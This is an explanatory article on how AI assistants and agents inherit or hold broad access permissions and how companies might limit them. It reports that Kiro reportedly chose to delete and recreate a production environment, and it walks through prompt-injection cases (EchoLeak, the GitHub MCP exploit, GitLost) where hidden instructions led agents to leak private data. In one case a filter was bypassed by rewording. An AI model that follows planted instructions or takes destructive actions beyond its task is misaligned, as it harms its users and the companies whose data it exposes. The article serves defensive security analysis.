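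Restricted Content Discovery hides a site from Copilot, agents and users' searches without changing who can open it. This makes the payroll folder hard to find again, but Dana can still open it if she has a link or remembers where it is, and an assistant that controls her browser could presumably navigate there too. The setting also applies regardless of permissions, so payroll staff lose Copilot's help with files they are supposed to use. Minasyan suggests it as a temporary measure for high-risk sites while someone sorts out the files.

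Sensitivity labels protect individual files. Microsoft's software can detect sensitive information and label a file automatically, and the label can encrypt the file or trigger a policy that stops Copilot from using it. Encryption is stronger because it can also restrict Dana. A Copilot policy leaves her access unchanged and may not apply to other assistants, as Microsoft's comparison also showed. Unlabelled files don't get either protection. Automatic detection should recognise a spreadsheet full of bank account numbers, but it might miss one that lists only names and salaries.

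Ke and Minasyan recommend finding the high-risk sites, applying interim protections to Copilot and then fixing the permissions. This order makes sense because a full clean-up takes time and hiding a site takes one setting. But a company may stop after the interim step, because the assistant no longer produces embarrassing answers and the remaining oversharing is hard to see. Neither of these Microsoft sources reports how much oversharing remains at companies that followed the advice.

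### Whether the fault lies in the permissions

Arguably, the assistant did nothing wrong, because it showed Dana a file that her company's own system allows her to read. If the company switches the assistant off, Dana can still open the folder, and so can anyone who steals her password. Correcting the permission removes access for both Dana and the assistant. Minasyan similarly describes Copilot as amplifying existing gaps in governance.

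This argument is mostly right about the payroll folder, including what to fix, but it is less convincing about who is responsible. Dana already had permission to open the file, and the assistant made her more likely to see it. A company that connects a powerful search tool to permissions it knows are loose has made a new decision with foreseeable results. Microsoft suggests an optional pilot in which Copilot can reach at most 100 popular, low-risk sites, which would make little sense if the assistant added nothing to the risk.

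The argument fails for Dana's permission to approve payments. A perfect access review would leave it in place, because she needs it for her job, and her assistant would still inherit it. Parkinson and colleagues give a similar example from programming. With one common type of token, a coding assistant connected to GitHub can use about 40 tools in every project its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project. The programmer may have a good reason to hold all of those permissions, in which case a clean-up would leave them in place.

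Oso concludes that companies should give agents their own identities with minimal permissions. That would let a company withhold payment approval from the assistant without taking it away from Dana. But software has had its own accounts for decades, and companies haven't kept the permissions on those minimal either. Microsoft found that software identities used only 3% of their permissions in 2023, barely more than the 2% for people and software combined.

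## Hidden instructions and mistakes carried out with the user's access

Suppose Dana's assistant reads the supplier's invoice with the hidden instruction while working on her summary. The instruction is to open the payroll folder and email the contents to an outside address, and the assistant requests the folder. The file store checks that the access token is genuine and valid, that its scope covers reading files, and that Dana may open the folder. Nobody removed her from the payroll group, so every check passes and the file store returns the files.

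The request would look the same if Dana had asked for the payroll herself. The attacker never contacts the file store or steals a password, because the assistant acts as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access on someone else's behalf. The email with the payroll attached also passes its permission check, since Dana is allowed to send mail to outside addresses.

Stronger sign-in checks don't help here. A second factor and short-lived tokens protect against someone who steals Dana's credentials, but her own assistant is using them. These checks don't prevent honest mistakes either. If Dana asks the assistant to "clear" some invoices, meaning to remove them from a list, and it approves them for payment instead, the payment system receives a valid approval from a clerk authorized to give it.

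### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

To steal data through an assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to have access to private data, read content the attacker can influence, and be able to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Dana's assistant has all three once it can read the payroll, open suppliers' invoices and send email.

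An administrator who reviews permissions one at a time could easily approve all three, because each is reasonable for an office assistant. Parkinson and colleagues write that the danger comes from the combination of permissions an agent holds, which no single request reveals. Willison had mainly worried that people would connect several tools that were harmless on their own. He then found that one widely used connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, provided all three.

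Data can leak through routes that can be hard to recognise. Even if a company stops its assistant from sending email, the assistant can still leak data by posting a comment on a public web page, or by writing the data into a web address that a program loads automatically.

Parkinson and colleagues build on a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, which forbids an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally or change something. The last item is broader than Willison's, and should be, because an attacker who wants Dana's assistant to approve a fake invoice doesn't need to get any data out.

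In this design, each property also counts until the session ends, even if the assistant loses the permission that introduced it. If the assistant reads the payroll folder in the morning and loses access at noon, the salaries are still in its conversation. Hidden instructions in an invoice that afternoon could make it leak them.

Following the rule strictly would prevent an office assistant from doing a large part of what people want it to do, which is to read outside mail, look something up in internal files and reply. Willison wrote that he didn't know the best fix, and advised people to be very careful with anything that combines the three.

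### How often hidden instructions succeed

Leading models usually ignore hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models, most released in 2025. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply concealed this from the user.

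Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

These percentages are hard to translate into risk for a real company. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger emailing Dana would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single round of attack, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen. However, the average includes clumsy attempts by beginners and leaves out many cases in which the agent took the harmful action but revealed it in its reply.

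A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers can easily try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the success rate in the competition stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated.

Newer models do better on old attacks. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), by autumn 2026 recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fell for less than 1% of attacks reused from the competition, though they might remain vulnerable to more sophisticated ones. Success rates also depend on the setting. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a command line and long technical tasks, and found attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average of 19.6% isn't a good guide to the leading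 assistants because the 19 models include small and old ones. None of these results justifies a company in assuming that its assistant will never be misled, and when it is, its permissions determine how much damage follows.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public accounts in *EchoLeak*. Copilot could read every email and file that the employee could open. The employee might have asked an ordinary question about a project, which Copilot could answer from a few internal documents without reading a stranger's email or sending the answer to anyone else.

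When the employee asked the question, Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email along with the internal material. Instructions in the email led Copilot to include confidential details in its answer, in a form that the employee's software sent to the attacker automatically, without a click. The attack got past both Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its restrictions on outside links.

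Nothing in this account suggests that Copilot's permission filter failed. The employee's own access was enough for the attacker.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack was possible, not that one caused losses.

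Narrower access would have reduced the loss without preventing the attack. Copilot couldn't have leaked the payroll if the employee hadn't been able to open it, which is another reason to clean up old permissions. But the attacker could still have taken the documents that Copilot legitimately needed to answer the question. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack fails if Copilot never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They based this on the attack's design and didn't reproduce it, but the argument seems sound because such email was the attacker's only route to the model.

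This kind of separation can also exclude information the user needs. When Dana asks what the company owes Harlow Supplies, for example, the answer may be in the supplier's emails. Reddy and Gujral would let users include outside material by explicitly asking for it, but an attack in that material could then get through.

ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent, used hidden instructions in an email in a connected Gmail account. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might not have detected the theft.

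### A public repository that led to private ones

GitHub stores code in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) described how a malicious issue could make a programmer's assistant act against its user's interests. The assistant used GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to outside tools.

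As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the connector could reach private information because it worked on the user's account. The assistant could therefore read the user's private repositories and propose changes to the public one. The researchers had asked the assistant, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in a single public repository, so it needed only read access to that repository.

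The assistant followed instructions hidden in one of the issues. It collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change that anyone could read. The information came from a test account and included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs says that GitHub's connector code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching it. As a safeguard, the assistant's program asked the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who kept watching would have had to notice that a request to read another repository was unrelated to the issues.

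Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token with only read access to that one repository would have prevented this leak. With that token, the assistant could not have opened the private repositories or published a proposed change. But the programmer's next request might need wider access, so someone would have to keep replacing the token.

Invariant Labs also recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but it considers ordinary tokens too rigid and suggests a rule that lets the agent use only one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, so it has an interest in finding tokens inadequate. Its rule would have stopped this leak too, because the assistant had to access both the public repository and the private ones. It would not stop a malicious issue from making the assistant damage the public repository.

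### The same problem in GitHub's automated workflows

GitHub later built its own product for agents, GitHub Agentic Workflows, with this kind of attack in mind. A team writes instructions in plain language, and an AI agent carries them out when a certain event occurs, such as someone assigning an issue. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design based on isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging. In July 2026, the security company Noma published a demonstration called GitLost, in which one of these workflows leaked a private file.

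According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, the agent could read the organisation's public and private repositories and post public comments. Its job was to read the title and text of a newly assigned issue and reply with a comment. As in the 2025 case, the job did not require access to private repositories.

Noma's researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched an introductory file from a private repository and posted it as a public comment. GitHub's safeguards had blocked one wording of the hidden instruction but let it through after a small change. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Noma used its own repositories, so no outside organisation lost data.

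GitHub's constraint on outputs didn't help, because a comment was the output the workflow was supposed to produce. An assistant that replies in public always has a way to send data out, and removing it would defeat the purpose of the workflow. The obvious alternative is to remove the assistant's access to private data.

GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says that a workflow's tools can normally read only the current repository and public ones. Before they can read other private repositories, someone has to add a personal token or register an application with its own access. A setting can then restrict the tools to the current repository, but without it they can reach every repository that the added credential can.

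Narrower access would therefore have prevented the leak, and Expert Insights reasonably describes the workflow as over-permissioned. A team might add the wider credential for a good reason, such as letting the agent check an issue against private code, and then forget that strangers write the issues. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed that GitHub add a warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation, and that GitHub hadn't done so when the article appeared.

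In the attack described in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the private repository's boundary kept the attacker from opening the file directly. It failed once the organisation gave an agent access both inside and outside the repository and let strangers write what the agent read. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in the article, therefore goes too far in concluding that a private repository "was never a security boundary".

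### An outage without an attacker

An assistant with too much access can also do damage when nobody is trying to mislead it. In December 2025, customers in part of China could not use AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud. On 20 February 2026, the *Financial Times* linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding assistant, but Amazon disputed the report.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a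 second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said that someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. In a statement quoted by The Stack, it said that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. It described the event as extremely limited and said it had received no inquiries from customers.

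A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that there had been at least two "small but entirely foreseeable" outages. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS.

The two accounts are compatible on permissions, however. The newspaper reported that Kiro had whatever access the engineer had, and Amazon said the engineer had more access than anyone expected. If both are right, Kiro inherited permissions that the engineer shouldn't have had.

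The dispute is mostly about whether to call the cause Kiro's choice to delete the environment or the role that allowed the deletion. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have, and the newspaper's sources say that Kiro chose to do it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't publish figures that would let anyone else check.

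Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. The Decoder thinks this casts some doubt on the claim of simple user error. The new requirement is weak evidence either way, because a sensible company would also add a second approval after a purely human mistake.

Neither side has said precisely what the engineer asked Kiro to do, so it's hard to know which permissions the task needed. If the task was a repair that could be made in place, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the interruption. If it required rebuilding part of the system, some permission to delete might have been necessary, and a second person's approval would have been the better protection.

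Checking for the three-part combination would not have flagged this case, because the accounts mention no private data, no text from an outsider and no attempt to send anything out. A company that guards only against data theft could still give its assistant permission to delete a production system.

### What a separate account would have changed

In all four cases, a separate agent account with equally broad permissions would have led to the same result. The receiving system would have checked the agent's permissions instead of the user's and allowed the request. The log might have named the agent, which would have helped an investigator but wouldn't have prevented a data leak or outage.

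A separate account would have helped least against EchoLeak. Copilot is useful because it can search an employee's own mail and files, so a separate account would need access to them too. An account serving many employees might need access to even more. An account limited to a few low-risk sites would have leaked less, but it would have made Copilot much less useful.

With the GitHub connector, the programmer could have prevented the leak by creating an account for the assistant with read access to only the public repository. A token for the programmer's own account with the same limit would also have prevented it. Because the protection comes from limiting access, the choice of account matters mainly when the user's access is hard to restrict, as it is when an assistant works in Dana's browser session.

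The workflow demonstration may already have used a separate identity. Neither SecurityWeek nor Expert Insights says whether Noma had added a person's token or an application's own credential, and the leak would have worked with either. In June 2026, GitHub began letting these workflows run on a built-in token, so teams no longer have to create and store a personal one (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). This removes a long-lived credential that somebody might steal. But a team that wants the agent to read other private repositories still has to add a credential for them, and that credential may be too broad.

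The Kiro incident is the strongest case for giving an agent its own account. The engineer's role was too broad, and Kiro inherited its permissions. If Kiro had used a separate account without permission to delete the environment, the deletion would have failed. But someone would have had to set up that account more carefully than the engineer's role, and an administrator in a hurry might have copied the role.

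## Giving the agent its own account, and how users can exceed their access through it

Suppose Dana's company wants an agent to compare each day's supplier invoices with its purchase orders overnight and leave her a list of discrepancies. Dana isn't signed in then, so the agent can't work through her session. It needs to read invoices and purchase orders, but it doesn't need to approve payments. A dedicated agent account suits this job well because an administrator can give it permission only to read those records.

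Giving the agent its own account becomes riskier when other people can ask the agent for things. The systems it uses check the agent's permissions, so people with fewer permissions than the agent may be able to exceed their own access through it.

### Registering the agent and naming someone responsible

Microsoft's system for agent accounts, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). Microsoft advises against giving an agent an ordinary application identity, because one can exist without anyone being responsible for it. It also advises against using an ordinary employee account, because sign-in policies written for people don't apply correctly to agents, and routine checks on employee accounts may remove the agent's access by mistake.

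Registration starts with a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The account an agent uses is called an agent identity, and a company can create many identities from one blueprint. Microsoft gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent" that a company deploys separately for North America, South America and several other sales teams. Each deployment has its own identity, but an administrator can disable them all, or withdraw one permission from them all, in a single step. Dana's company might likewise deploy a separate invoice checker for each subsidiary, all from one blueprint.

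Each blueprint and agent identity must have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. Microsoft also lets each have owners, who look after credentials and settings. For the invoice checker, the sponsor might be Dana's manager, who knows whether the company still needs it, and the owner might be someone in IT. The manager could disable the agent but couldn't change its settings. According to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, she would need an owner or an administrator to turn it back on.

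The sponsor rule addresses a weakness of older service accounts. Microsoft says that without sponsors and owners, nobody is accountable when an agent accumulates too many permissions or someone needs to suspend it. But the rule can be met without anyone choosing a sponsor. If an employee creates an agent through an application and doesn't name a sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor, and they might not realise it.

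### Getting a token with no user present

The invoice checker's identity has no password, key or certificate of its own. The blueprint holds the credentials for every agent created from it. At two in the morning, the software that runs the invoice checker gets an access token as follows, in the sequence Microsoft describes:

1. The software sends the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies which agent identity it wants to use.
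2. Entra checks the credential and returns an intermediate token. This token is only good for requesting another one.
3. The software sends the intermediate token back, this time as the invoice checker, and specifies the service it wants to reach.
4. Entra returns an access token for that service, which carries the permissions that an administrator has granted to the invoice checker.
5. The software attaches the access token to its request for the day's invoices.

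Nobody signs in. An administrator approved the agent's access, perhaps months earlier, instead of a user approving it on an OAuth consent page. That approval covers every nightly run.

Microsoft recommends a managed identity as the blueprint's credential. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, supplies this identity to software running there, so the customer doesn't have to store a secret. Microsoft warns against using client secrets, which work like passwords, outside development.

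Keeping credentials on the blueprint gives a company fewer to protect, but Compass Security (2026), which tested Entra Agent ID independently, notes that a stolen one could affect every agent under that blueprint. It also found that a blueprint's owner can add a new credential and then authenticate as any of those agents. An owner whose own account can't read payroll could therefore read it through an agent that can, without prompting the model.

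### Permissions that Entra blocks and permissions that it allows

An administrator can give an agent access to a single resource, such as one store of encryption keys, or permissions that cover the whole organisation. Microsoft blocks some of the most powerful options. Administrators can't make an agent a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator or a User Administrator, and they can't grant it the permission to change every user account. Microsoft reasons that these privileges are meant for a human administrator acting with careful intent, whereas an agent can make damaging changes quickly and at scale.

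Microsoft says that only lower-privileged roles remain available, but its list includes Global Reader, Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator. The three administrator roles manage a company's email, files and chat, and are lower-privileged only in comparison with control of the whole directory. None of the four roles is suitable for an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders.

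In June 2026, Compass Security tested whether it could assign 1,041 permissions, across 79 services and other resources, to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Many of the allowed permissions are presumably harmless, but they include six that Compass Security considers dangerous, some of which have much the same effect as blocked ones. For example, Entra refused a permission to manage all of the organisation's applications but allowed another that can add credentials to them. In a demonstration, control of an agent with one of the six was enough to gain full administrative control of the directory. Microsoft says that its list of allowed permissions will change, so it may have closed some of these gaps since June.

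Excess permissions can also be hard to see. An administrator can grant a permission to a blueprint, and the agents under it inherit that permission if the blueprint allows inheritance. Compass Security found that inherited permissions don't appear when someone examines the agent identity. A reviewer who looks up the invoice checker and sees two permissions could miss a third that it inherited.

### When an agent needs an account that looks like a user

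Suppose the company also wants suppliers to email invoices directly to the agent. In Microsoft 365, a mailbox has to belong to a user account, and the agent identity isn't one.

The agent's user account, described earlier, solves this. An administrator has to authorize the blueprint to create the account, and then authorize the agent identity to use it for particular purposes, such as reading mail. Because the account has no password, the software needs one more exchange to get a token, in which it presents both the blueprint's token and the agent identity's token.

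The account can gain permissions from the groups it joins. Microsoft also allows it in dynamic groups, which add members automatically by rule. If the rule for the accounts department's group covers every user whose department is "Accounts", the agent could gain the group's permissions without anyone adding it. Microsoft originally didn't let administrators assign custom roles to these accounts, but has since lifted that restriction, according to EntraDiff.

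According to EntraDiff, a sign-in policy that a company applies to all users doesn't cover agents' user accounts, and administrators have to select agents separately. A company that requires every user to connect from an approved network might wrongly assume that the rule covers its agents too.

Microsoft recommends adding a user account only if the agent must use a system that requires one. The invoice checker can read invoices overnight without a user account, but it would need one to have its own mailbox.

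### What a separate account does well

The invoice checker can have less access than any employee. Even the most junior person in accounts needs a mailbox, a calendar and the staff handbook, but the agent needs none of these. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to send out the payroll, the agent will fail because its account can't read the payroll. The supplier might still get other suppliers' invoices, because the agent needs to read those.

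The agent also keeps working when Dana is on holiday, and its access stays the same when she changes jobs. An agent that relies on its users' sign-ins can't do this. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming, has a setting that requires each user to sign in to every service an agent uses. Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents fail under that setting because nobody is there to sign in.

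If the agent starts producing nonsense, an administrator can disable its account without locking Dana out of hers. Microsoft recommends a separate identity for each deployed agent partly for this reason. The company using the agents can then disable or update one without affecting the rest, and each agent's actions appear under its own name.

### Three people and one office assistant

The invoice checker does one job and reports to one person. Suppose the company then builds a general office assistant, gives it a dedicated account and makes it available to everyone in the team chat. Its users include Dana; Ruth, the payroll manager; and Tomas, a temporary warehouse worker. An administrator has finally removed Dana from the old payroll group.

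Dana wants the assistant to answer questions about invoices, Ruth wants help with payroll, and Tomas wants to know when deliveries are due. The administrator gives the assistant only three permissions, one to read each set of records.

| Person | Can read directly | Can also read by asking the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, accounts clerk | Supplier invoices | Payroll and delivery schedule |
| Ruth, payroll manager | Payroll | Supplier invoices and delivery schedule |
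| Tomas, temporary warehouse worker | Delivery schedule | Supplier invoices and payroll |

The payroll system denies Tomas access if he tries to open it himself. But if he asks the assistant what the forklift drivers earn, the model requests the payroll records and the surrounding software attaches the assistant's access token. The payroll system then checks whether the assistant may read payroll. The assistant has that permission because Ruth needs it to, so the system returns the records and Tomas gets his answer.

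The assistant is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, even though Tomas hasn't stolen anything or hidden any instructions. He may not even know that he isn't supposed to have this information.

This is hard to catch because the assistant seems to follow the least-privilege rule. Someone reviewing its account would find three permissions, all in regular use, and couldn't remove any of them without making the assistant useless to somebody. But the assistant needs only one of them to answer Tomas's questions.

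The problem also grows with the number of users. The assistant needs every permission that at least one user needs, so it can end up with more access than any single employee has. If the company's lawyer starts using the assistant for help with contracts, the administrator gives it permission to read contracts, and Dana, Ruth and Tomas can then get at them too.

The risk is greater when the agent's account can also make changes. Many companies have one person enter a supplier's bank details and another approve the payments, so that no one can invent a supplier and pay themselves alone. If the assistant helps both people, its account needs both permissions. Anyone who can talk to the assistant could then ask it to do both, even though the company keeps these duties separate for its employees.

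The Hacker News gives a similar example about Databricks, a platform for storing and analysing data. A technology and marketing company with about 1,000 employees gives its marketing agent broad access so it can serve several roles. John, a new hire with deliberately limited permissions, asks the agent to analyse churn, meaning how many customers leave. The agent gives him detailed, sensitive data about specific customers that he couldn't access directly.

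This is an illustration rather than a documented incident. The article doesn't name the company or date the events, and it comes from Wing Security, which sells software for detecting the problem. The mechanism is still sound, because it requires only an agent with more access than the person asking and no check on that person. Someone gave an agent broad access to customer data and let John use it, so the article's claim that "nothing was misconfigured" is true only in the sense that each component worked as designed.

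### Agents that run on their creator's access

Users can also exceed their access through an agent that has no dedicated account. An employee who builds an agent in Copilot Studio, whom Microsoft calls the maker, can connect its tools to other services using their own sign-in. Everyone who then uses the agent works with the maker's permissions.

Suppose Ruth builds an agent to answer questions about holiday allowances. She connects it to the personnel files with her own account, tests it and shares it with the whole company. The agent can answer Tomas's questions because it reads the files as Ruth, but it can also read whatever else her connection allows, possibly including salaries. This is inherited access, but the access comes from the agent's builder instead of the person using it. The administrator of the office assistant at least had to choose its permissions, whereas Ruth probably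 saw connecting her account as a way to get the agent working.

Microsoft (2026) lists this arrangement among ten common mistakes it has seen in companies' agents. In its opening example, a member of the support team builds a help-desk agent, connects it to an internal database, and then turns off the sign-in requirement, reasoning that only employees will use it. Microsoft says this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems.

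It isn't entirely clear how easily a maker can do this by accident. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio's connectors and automated workflows use the end user's credentials by default, and that makers see a warning before publishing if they choose their own instead. But Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that the default is the maker's credentials. Microsoft's list of mistakes partly supports him, because it describes maker credentials as the default for "certain tools". The most likely explanation is that the default differs between tools, in which case a maker who sets one tool correctly could easily miss another.

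Administrators can now block agents from using maker credentials. A Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio gave 25 August 2026 as the general release date for this control and said that it would be off by default. When an administrator turns it on, every tool in every affected agent immediately starts requiring the user's own sign-in, and agents that run overnight stop working. A company that has both overnight agents and agents whose users can sign in may have to separate them before it can use the control. In July, Microsoft (2026) was also developing a feature that would prevent makers from sharing agents that rely on their credentials.

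Since September 2026, Microsoft has been automatically giving an Entra agent identity to Copilot Studio agents that lack one, according to EntraDiff. Administrators can manage these accounts, but the change solves Ruth's problem only if the agent's tools also stop using her connection. Someone still has to choose the new account's permissions, and an account that can read all the personnel files would expose the same salaries to Tomas.

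### Checking the person who asks

A shared agent can check who is asking and refuse requests that go beyond that person's permissions. This prevents users from exceeding their access through the agent, provided that something other than the model makes the check.

Adding a line to the assistant's instructions, such as "Only discuss payroll with payroll staff", is the easiest safeguard to try, but it doesn't change what the payroll system does. If the model requests the payroll records anyway, the software attaches the same valid token and the system returns them.

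The model also can't verify who the user is. Unless the software supplies the user's name, the model has only what the user types, and Tomas can type that he is Ruth. Supplying the name from his sign-in helps with that lie, but the model still has to apply the rule correctly to every question, however Tomas words it and whatever other text is in the model's input. As David C argues about prompt injection, a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A line about payroll is therefore text that usually, but not always, influences the output.

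A user can get around the rule even if the model tries to follow it. Suppose the assistant decides that averages are harmless because they don't reveal anyone's salary. Tomas asks for the average pay of the five forklift drivers and learns that it is £31,000. He then asks for the average without Bill, which is £30,500. The five drivers earn £155,000 in total and the four without Bill earn £122,000, so Bill earns £33,000. A check that stopped the assistant from reading payroll for Tomas would have prevented both answers.

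Instructions are still worth writing to guide the agent's behaviour, but they don't replace permissions. In its list of mistakes, Microsoft describes instructions as the main way to align a model with its intended purpose, and warns that an agent without them is more likely to drift or take actions nobody planned.

A proper check happens in ordinary software. Microsoft advises developers to require policy checks and approvals before an agent acts. In the office assistant, the software could take Tomas's identity from his chat sign-in, look up whether he may read payroll, and, if he may not, refuse the model's request before it reaches the payroll system. The result wouldn't depend on how he phrased the question.

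This approach has the weakness that AWS's design is meant to avoid. The assistant's own credential stays as powerful as before, so one tool without the check would expose the payroll. It is safer for the payroll system itself to check the user's access, but it can only do that if the request identifies the user.

Copilot Studio's end-user credentials provide this. When Tomas asks a question that requires the payroll system, the agent prompts him to sign in to it or uses a session he already has. The request runs under his identity, and the system refuses it. But the agent is then using Tomas's access instead of its own, so it can't do the same work overnight. The next section covers tokens that name both Tomas and the agent, which let the receiving system check both sets of permissions.

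### When the check accepts a false identity

Any check on the requester depends on knowing who the requester is. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a flaw in how ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests and other internal work, identified requesters. He called the flaw BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow lets outside chat programs send messages to its assistants, so it has to match each sender to a ServiceNow account. Costello found that one connection method used the same secret for every customer and then accepted an email address as proof of the sender's identity. Someone who had never logged in could therefore pose as any user, and the AI agents would act with that user's permissions.

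In Costello's demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator got an agent to create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before making the changes, but it asked the impostor, who agreed.

The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), includes ServiceNow's own description of the flaw, which confirms that someone without a login could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The record, published on 12 January 2026, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow had fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, and told CyberScoop it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then.

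BodySnatcher is a different problem from the shared-agent one. ServiceNow's agents worked within a particular user's permissions but had the wrong user, whereas Tomas gets payroll data because nobody checks his permissions. A company that adds a requester check to its office assistant needs to identify the requester correctly and check that person's permissions. BodySnatcher is still sometimes useful as a warning about powerful agents, and ServiceNow did remove the example agent that Costello had used.

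### The cost of keeping agents apart

The company could also split the office assistant into three assistants, each with one permission and open only to people who already have that permission. If Tomas asked the delivery assistant about payroll, it would have no payroll data to give him. This works well when everyone in a group has the same access. It works less well if Ruth's deputy is allowed to see the pay of hourly staff but not of managers, because the payroll assistant would then need its own access check or the company would need a fourth assistant.

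A company with 12 departments and five kinds of agent would have 60 agent identities if each department had its own agent of each kind. Under Entra's design, it could use five blueprints with as few as five credentials, but each credential would give access to 12 agents. A separate blueprint for every agent would limit the damage from a stolen credential but leave the company with 60 credentials to protect. These counts exclude passwords or keys that makers paste directly into an agent's logic, which Microsoft lists as a mistake. Other people may be able to read them there, and nobody replaces them regularly.

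All 60 identities need sponsors, and Microsoft offers automated workflows that notify managers and transfer sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. These keep the sponsor field up to date, but a new sponsor who inherits 15 agents may not know what any of them does. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had learned from the preview of Agent ID that few organisations knew how many agents they had. Entra also has a setting that lets any user create a blueprint, according to EntraDiff, which is convenient for employees but makes the agents harder to track.

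The organisation also has to pay for a licence. Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026) lists Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, at $15 per user per month, or $36,000 a year for 200 employees. The licence covers all agents acting on behalf of a licensed user, so splitting one such assistant into three doesn't triple the bill. Splitting it mostly adds to the time people spend deciding on and reviewing permissions.

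Automation can help remove agents that nobody uses. EntraDiff describes an optional policy, still in preview, that sends a notice after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would remove a lot of abandoned experiments, but it would also disable an agent that prepares the year-end accounts each January. Entra would disable that agent in the spring, and its sponsor would need help from an owner or an administrator to turn it back on the following January.

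## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Tomas could read the payroll through the office assistant because the payroll system checked only the assistant's permissions. If the assistant used each person's permissions instead, Tomas would gain no extra access, but an assistant working for Dana could approve payments because she can. A company can avoid both problems by checking every request against both the user's permissions and the assistant's.

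### The overlap between two sets of permissions

This rule is permission intersection. The sign ∩ stands for the overlap between two sets:

allowed = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Suppose the administrator hasn't yet removed Dana from the payroll group. She can read invoices, read payroll and approve payments. Her assistant's account can read invoices, read contracts and draft mail from the purchasing department's mailbox, which Dana can't use.

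| Permission | Dana | The agent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payroll | Yes | No | No |
| Approve payments | Yes | No | No |
| Read contracts | No | Yes | No |
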